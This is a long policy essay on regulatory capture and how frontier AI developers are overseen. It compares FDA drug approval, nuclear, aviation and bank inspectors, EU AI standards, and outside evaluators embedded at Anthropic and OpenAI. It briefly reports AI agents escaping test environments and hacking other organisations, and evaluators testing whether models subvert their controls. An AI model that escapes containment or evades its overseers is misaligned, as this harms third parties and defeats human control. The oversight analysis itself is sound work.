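Anyone may submit written comments on rules that American agencies propose. One worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI from ten agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments and analysed the 2,664 left after removing very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

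In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups gave more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations gave 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

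Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of the self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI rules by flooding the comment process with evidence. But it does not show that their comments have little effect, because Tran and colleagues counted sources and did not check whether any rule changed. A company's most useful contribution may be a fact about its own systems, for which it has no source to cite. Earlier research on other subjects found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a study of comments misses.

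### How far the safeguards have been used

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and after citing one it can restrict or withdraw the citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects. As of February 2026 it had cited no standard for the AI Act and had not used any of these powers on a finished AI standard. But it has intervened earlier in the process. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. This review and the decision on ISO/IEC 42001 suggest that the Commission does more than approve whatever it receives.

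Outsiders can comment on drafts but cannot learn who proposed a clause, which makes the process harder to check. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, wrote to the Commission about the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had said that it did not itself hold records of the experts' affiliations. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

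The Code had independent chairs and published drafts, which makes its history easier to follow. Its enforcement is only beginning. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October 2026. By early December it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's position on this will affect how much of a developer's internal work it can supervise.

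### Rewriting a standard that companies already use

Suppose the Commission cites a standard on bias in 2027, and two years later researchers find that its tests miss a common form of discrimination. If a member state objected, the Commission could withdraw the citation without a new law. But companies would then lose their presumption of compliance and still have to meet their legal duty under the Act. Those that had built their testing and paperwork around the standard would have good reason to ask for a long transition, as would the Commission to grant it.

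A replacement standard would need drafting, public comment and a vote by national bodies on which many of the same companies sit. The first attempt had produced no cited standard almost three years after the Commission's request. More than a third of the standards in preparation closely resembled international ones, according to a 2024 CEN and CENELEC progress chart, so a stricter European text could also force companies to work differently in Europe than elsewhere.

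The Commission could bypass the committee by writing what the act calls common specifications. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This option makes a weak standard easier to replace than a weak statute, provided the Commission has enough technical staff to write something better.

The Code is easier to revise because no national body has to vote on it. But developers sign it voluntarily, so if the Commission made it much stricter, some could withdraw. Like Meta, which refused to sign, they would then be outside the Code, and officials would have to judge each company's compliance separately.

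## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

An American drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas an AI developer that leaves the EU's Code of Practice can keep selling its models while officials work out whether it complies with the law. Drug makers spend more on federal lobbying than almost any other industry, but they have never got rid of the need for FDA approval. They have had more success in changing how quickly the agency decides and how much evidence it requires.

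### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor, and she later read reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days started again, and Merrell complained to her superiors.

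In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had only a few cases, but Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and about 20,000 patients had taken them.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was failing when newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of the bill that October. Companies now had to show through controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as prove that it was safe, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not respond. The industry lost on testing, which the public was suddenly following, but it avoided the limits on drug patents that Kefauver had proposed to lower prices.

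Critics say the law had little to do with the disaster. An article in Regulation (2024), the Cato Institute's journal, points out that Kelsey was still reviewing thalidomide and had not rejected it. It also quotes two drug researchers who think the drug could have passed the tests that the 1962 law required. The researchers may be right about the animal tests of the time, but the law also tightened control over experimental drugs and required doctors to get patients' consent. These rules would have made it much harder for Merrell to hand out tablets.

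### Why companies defer to the agency

Daniel Carpenter's 2010 history *Reputation and Power* gives the fullest explanation of the FDA's strength. Carpenter, who later devised the test for capture with David Moss, argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of its limits.

In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter described three kinds of power the FDA holds. The agency can order companies to do things, such as accept inspections, and it can veto a new drug. It also shapes the terms in which everyone else thinks about drugs, which he calls conceptual power. For instance, rules the agency wrote after 1962 divided clinical trials into three phases, and researchers all over the world now plan their work around those phases.

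The FDA's veto affects companies long before the agency uses it. A company that expects a refusal will ask officials what evidence they want, run a larger trial, or abandon the drug. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* repeats a story that G. Kirk Raab, who became president of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1985, liked to tell. As a young salesman in the Amazon, Raab tried to cross an airstrip to catch his plane, and a Brazilian soldier pointed a rifle at him until he understood that he could not cross. Raab thought drug companies were in the same position with the FDA.

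But a legal veto is not enough if politicians overrule it whenever a company complains. The FDA employs its own doctors, chemists and statisticians, who reanalyse the data from a company's trials instead of relying on the company's summary. Doctors and academic scientists respect that work, so it would be awkward for a senator to dismiss it. As Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), most of the public believes the agency has kept them safe. Companies benefit from its reputation too, because doctors trust the drugs it approves.

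Reputation also explains some of the agency's faults. Approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation more than delaying a good one, because the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and appear before Congress, while people who die during a delay usually don't know that the drug could have saved them. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to the people harmed by delays, and the agency sped up its reviews of HIV drugs.

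*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds the theory less helpful in explaining what motivates regulators. The theory is hard to test because either strictness or leniency could be explained as the agency protecting its reputation, with scientists in the first case and patients in the second. The historical evidence that companies feared the agency is much firmer than the evidence that reputation was the main reason.

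### Fees and deadlines

By the late 1980s the FDA was short of staff and slow to review drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return it promised to decide most of them by a deadline. The fee for a major application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for about two thirds of the agency's work on drugs.

The agency promised to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six. Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got useful drugs sooner. Opponents of the fees warned that the agency would depend too heavily on the companies it regulates, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription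 for Error?* (2008).

Carpenter tested part of that worry with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They took the new drugs that the FDA had reviewed since 1950 and looked at when it approved each one. After 1992, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared the drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times:

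| Later problem | Odds, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff also disputed some of the data, and the journal published a correction. Drugs still under review near the deadline may be harder cases, which would be more likely to cause problems later even if reviewers hadn't rushed. Still, the bunching is strong evidence that deadlines changed what reviewers did. Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

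The deadlines came with the fees, but they are a separate problem. Congress could pay for more reviewers out of taxes and still set deadlines, or keep the fees and drop the deadlines. The fees give the industry a different kind of leverage because the fee law expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies before each renewal. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to dismiss many of its reviewers. The expiry date therefore gives the companies a chance to bargain, whereas an expiry date on a law that overrides state AI rules would give the public that chance.

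### Aducanumab

The FDA damaged its standing with scientists by approving aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because the drug did not seem to be working. It then analysed more of the data and found that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the trial with the favourable result was good enough evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, none said yes, and one was unsure.

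The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through a faster route that accepts an indirect sign of benefit. In this case, the sign was the drug's removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in a single year, and called the process "rife with irregularities".

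One explanation for the approval is the FDA's close contact with Biogen. Another is that patients' groups had pleaded for the drug, while others advised the agency against approving it. The approval did Biogen little good. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, many hospitals would not use it, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. Even with FDA approval, the company still had to convince doctors and insurers, who could read the trial results for themselves.

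### The cost of a strict regulator

Many economists think the FDA is too strict. In 1973, Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago published the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost. Companies introduced about 42 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier market trends to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the drop to the law. He then subtracted the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs from the value of the good drugs they never got, and estimated a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescription drugs.

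Officials and doctors largely dismissed this research. An essay from the Cato Institute describes its reception as "exceedingly chilly". But there were also serious replies to it:

- The number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law passed. It fell in Britain too, which had no such law, though less steeply. The law probably caused part of the American decline and not all of it.
- A count treats every new drug as equally valuable. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed drugs approved on safety evidence alone between 1938 and 1962, a large share failed. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.
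- Doctors cannot easily learn from experience whether a drug works, because many patients recover without one. Controlled trials produce knowledge that companies had little reason to pay for before 1962.

These replies don't refute Peltzman's basic point that a regulator with the power to refuse products will sometimes refuse or delay good ones. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* adds newer evidence that more companies entered the market and prices fell after a 2017 law lowered the barriers to making generic drugs. It also finds that accelerating the approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

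### Would licences protect large AI developers?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He said the rules should not burden small companies. Critics, including the investor Marc Andreessen, suspected that the leading companies wanted a government-protected cartel.

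Evidence from the drug industry gives this suspicion some support. By the early 1970s a new drug took eight to ten years and more than $10 million to develop, several times as much as before 1962, and a larger share of new drugs came from the biggest firms. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows how regulation can favour established firms without capture. It models an honest regulator that learns about companies over time. The regulator approves familiar companies faster because it is less uncertain about them, so newcomers wait longer even though nobody has lobbied to keep them out.

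However, small companies now discover a large share of new drugs, and often sell them to large companies that can afford the final trials. Regulators can also design a licence to help newcomers. Since 1984, a generic manufacturer has only had to show that its product is equivalent to an approved drug, without repeating the original trials. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions.

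The effect in AI would depend on how large the cost was and who had to pay it. If a licence required $20 million of testing for each model, it would add 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but double the cost of a $20 million model. A threshold that exempted the cheaper model would remove most of the problem, if the regulator could lower it when cheap models became dangerous. Free models with downloadable weights would be harder to accommodate, because nobody directly earns back the cost of a licence from them.

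OpenAI has since stopped campaigning for licences. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release AI systems. The company now favours federal testing without the power to block releases, and in 2026 it asked policymakers to increase funding and support for the government's testing centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If licences were a good way to exclude rivals, OpenAI would probably have pressed harder for them. We can't infer from the reversal what Altman wanted in 2023, though, because a company risks little by asking for licences that Congress is unlikely to create.

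A newer plan for AI deserves more of this suspicion. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House has signed an accord on AI with six frontier developers, and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. The task force behind the plan, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so the standards would be voluntary at first. If Congress later made them compulsory, the established companies could set the conditions for competitors to enter the market, with no scientific agency to check their reasons.

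### The revolving door

Job moves between the FDA and drug companies are common. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the agency. Of the 26 who had left, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug maker Pfizer less than three months after he stepped down as FDA commissioner in 2019. People often cite such moves as proof of capture. The moves establish a possible motive for leniency, but they don't show how anyone decided a case.

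Studies of officials' decisions have linked later private-sector jobs to both leniency and toughness. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Among 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases, those who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had generally been tougher enforcers, for example by recovering more money. Some groups of lawyers, however, showed signs of leniency.

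The difference may lie in what the next employer wants. A firm that defends clients against the government wants someone who has proved good at winning such cases, whereas a firm that needs patents benefits from an examiner who grants them. Lobbying firms pay for connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

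Nobody has done a comparable study of AI regulators, who are few and new. Developers would value a former government evaluator's skill at finding dangerous behaviour, which gives evaluators a reason to be thorough. But developers would also value knowledge of which results will worry officials, which gives evaluators a reason to acquire that too. A ban on evaluators going to work for developers would protect against this second motive, but it would make it very hard for governments to hire anyone who understands frontier models. A waiting period before officials may work for a company whose models they have tested would hinder hiring less.

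### Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023. The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

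| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A much smaller team, with an acting head |
| Annual budget | £66 million, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million |
| Pay | Most technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale, and more under special hiring rules |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
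| Power to block a release | None | None |

The British figures come from AISI and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute pays less than AI companies do but has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT.

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American center would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The $28 million would be close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version that runs basic tests. IFP puts the center's current budget at about $15 million because it counts a loan from a federal technology fund.

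The American center's independence has also weakened. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had told the center to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (Reuters 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). ABC News quotes critics who fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, but it also reports the view that a closer link to the president could bring more money and attention. None of this proves that developers asked for the changes, and OpenAI's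 request for a stronger center is evidence against it.

The end of publication may matter more than the budget. The FDA built its reputation by making decisions that outside doctors and scientists could judge. If the center's findings stay inside the White House, outside scientists cannot judge its work and have no reason to defend it when a president or a company wants to ignore it. Its official mission also has conflicting aims. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government and gives it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

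A House committee voted in June to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center harder for a president to abolish, but a statute would not by itself give it access to models. Even for the emergency suspensions in the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show the danger, whereas the 1962 drug law requires the company to produce the evidence first.

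Britain's institute has better scientists and more money, but it depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement is under threat (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time, and the institute could not object in court. In October the British government said it would consider new rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, but it did not promise the institute a right to see models before release (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

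Both governments are also drawing on the industry's resources. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In Washington, IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects at the American center. These arrangements are much smaller than the FDA's fees and may be the quickest way to get the work done. But a laboratory that builds its methods on donated models will need the donors again when the credits run out, much as the FDA needs drug companies to agree to new fees every five years.

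## Inspectors inside companies: nuclear plants, aircraft and banks

The FDA judges a drug mostly from data the company sends in. Some other American regulators station their own staff inside the companies they oversee, or appoint some of the companies' employees to do part of the checking. Nuclear plants, aircraft makers and banks have had such arrangements for decades, and all three industries have had serious failures under them. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices, and Anthropic compares its version to bank supervision.

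### Nuclear plants

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build reactors and ensure the reactors were safe. Critics accused it of playing down hazards to keep the industry growing. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and responsibility for research and promotion to a separate body that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

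The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors to plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its rules require a plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors may not own shares in nuclear companies. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years, so that they do not come to identify with the people they inspect. Compulsory fees from the industry fund most of the NRC's work, so an owner who dislikes a finding cannot stop paying. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down.

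All of this was in place at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the NRC warned that metal nozzles in the lids of some reactors could crack, and asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

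The NRC's inspector general concluded that year that concern for FirstEnergy's finances had strongly influenced the delay. In his view, the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its past inspections, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. But the NRC's own staff at the site knew that filters inside the reactor building had been clogging with boric acid and rust, though they had not worked out the cause.

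The 1974 separation has also weakened. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The study of drug reviews by Carpenter and his colleagues gives some reason to worry about such deadlines.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

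The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. That May a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and Congress removed the duty a few months later. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that the FAA had a conflict of interest, and did not mean to change how it worked.

The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises private individuals to do much of the checking. Traditionally, the FAA appointed these people and they reported to its engineers, although the manufacturer paid their salaries. Under a system that the FAA created in 2005 and Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing picked and managed them, and the FAA supervised the unit they worked in as a whole. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and the FAA office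 that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot, based on the reading of a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of them.

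In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

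As part of an investigation, the House transportation committee published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the respondents who did the FAA's work, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables.

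Delegation had existed for decades while flying became extremely safe, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design were dangerous enough that the FAA should check them itself. A December 2020 law tries to correct this by requiring manufacturers to disclose details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA to review critical design features before delegating them. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work.

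The 2020 law has not settled the matter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. This was a manufacturing fault rather than a design one, but the next month an expert group set up under the law reported that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could still face retaliation. The FAA had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing final safety certificates for each new MAX, but in September 2025 it let Boeing do this again in alternate weeks.

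The NRC had been free of any duty to promote its industry for 27 years when it let Davis-Besse keep running, and the FAA for more than 20 when it certified the MAX. Removing that duty gives an agency a clearer mandate, but it does not provide engineers, a way to learn what a company has left out, or the willingness to impose a large cost when the evidence is incomplete. The FDA's in-house scientists give it more technical expertise, and more ability to find what a company has left out, than the FAA had at Boeing.

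### Bank examiners

Federal examiners have long worked inside the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much.

Beim's 2009 report, which drew on interviews with New York Fed staff, found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. As a result, examiners looked less hard for problems and followed up less forcefully on those they found. One person told Beim's team that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus softened their conclusions. Examiners needed bankers' cooperation to get information, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the bankers.

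The report is unusually candid, but it relies on what people at one institution remembered after a disaster, and it cannot show how much harm tougher examiners would have prevented. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) had better data for a related question. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. The rules were the same, so who did the inspecting mattered, although state officials may have been lenient to protect local economies rather than the banks.

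### Evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, after both companies' AI agents had escaped from test environments.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.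 Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

METR has already publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that that part did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about risk.

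The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and did. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and spreading such information could be dangerous. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outside researchers cannot tell whether they would have agreed with METR's reading.

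Bank examiners' reports are also mostly secret, so the public learns more from METR than from the Federal Reserve. But the Federal Reserve can order a bank to change its practices, while METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

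Beim worried about ties like these, though METR's May review is some evidence that they do not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. A cap on how long one person may evaluate one company, like the NRC's seven-year limit, would help eventually, but for now few people could take over.

### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms most clearly. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a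 serious gap, because some of the incidents of 2026 happened inside companies.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

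Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. By contrast, an NRC inspector can walk into a control room unannounced. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By 4 December Apollo was saying that the limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering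 "one part of one model's training".

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end it | Who can keep findings from the public | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspectors at nuclear plants | Plant owners, through compulsory fees | The NRC or Congress | The NRC, within the law | The NRC |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing | The FAA or Boeing | The FAA and Boeing | The FAA |
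| Federal Reserve examiners at banks | The Federal Reserve, partly from fees on large banks | The Federal Reserve or Congress | The Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic or METR | Anthropic, within set categories | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | It lasts six weeks | OpenAI, for non-public information | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

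The committee in the last row can halt the release of a model, under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025. Transluce can take disputes to the committee and will give it the unredacted report, but the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could also receive the unredacted reports from METR and Transluce, which would give their evidence a second reader without disclosing it to competitors.

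### Paying the evaluator

METR can risk displeasing a developer. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and as of 2025 it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it used free computing credits. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also brought in as an evaluator, has less freedom to do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source of funding exists yet.

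Good experimental evidence supports Anthropic on this point. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much the payment mattered by itself. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive, so an AI evaluator has more room to be lenient without lying.

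Both companies admitted evaluators voluntarily, as Mowshowitz points out about OpenAI. Gyges suspects that Anthropic's plan is an attempt to evade real oversight. Against that, the company has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Yet voluntary arrangements can become the starting point for law, as developers' safety frameworks did in SB 53. If Congress or a state wrote today's terms into a statute, including the developer's right to decide what falls under a redaction, a temporary concession by METR would become much harder to undo.

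### Ball's private regulators

The policy analyst Dean Ball would give outside evaluators a legal role without creating a federal AI agency. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misuses their model to harm somebody.

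Ball makes the usual argument that regulators can be captured because they defer to the companies whose technical knowledge they need, but he worries more about other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose from AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow it down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's work. Competing private bodies would be harder to capture all at once. Ball also doubts that Congress would fund an agency properly, and the small budget of the American testing center supports that doubt.

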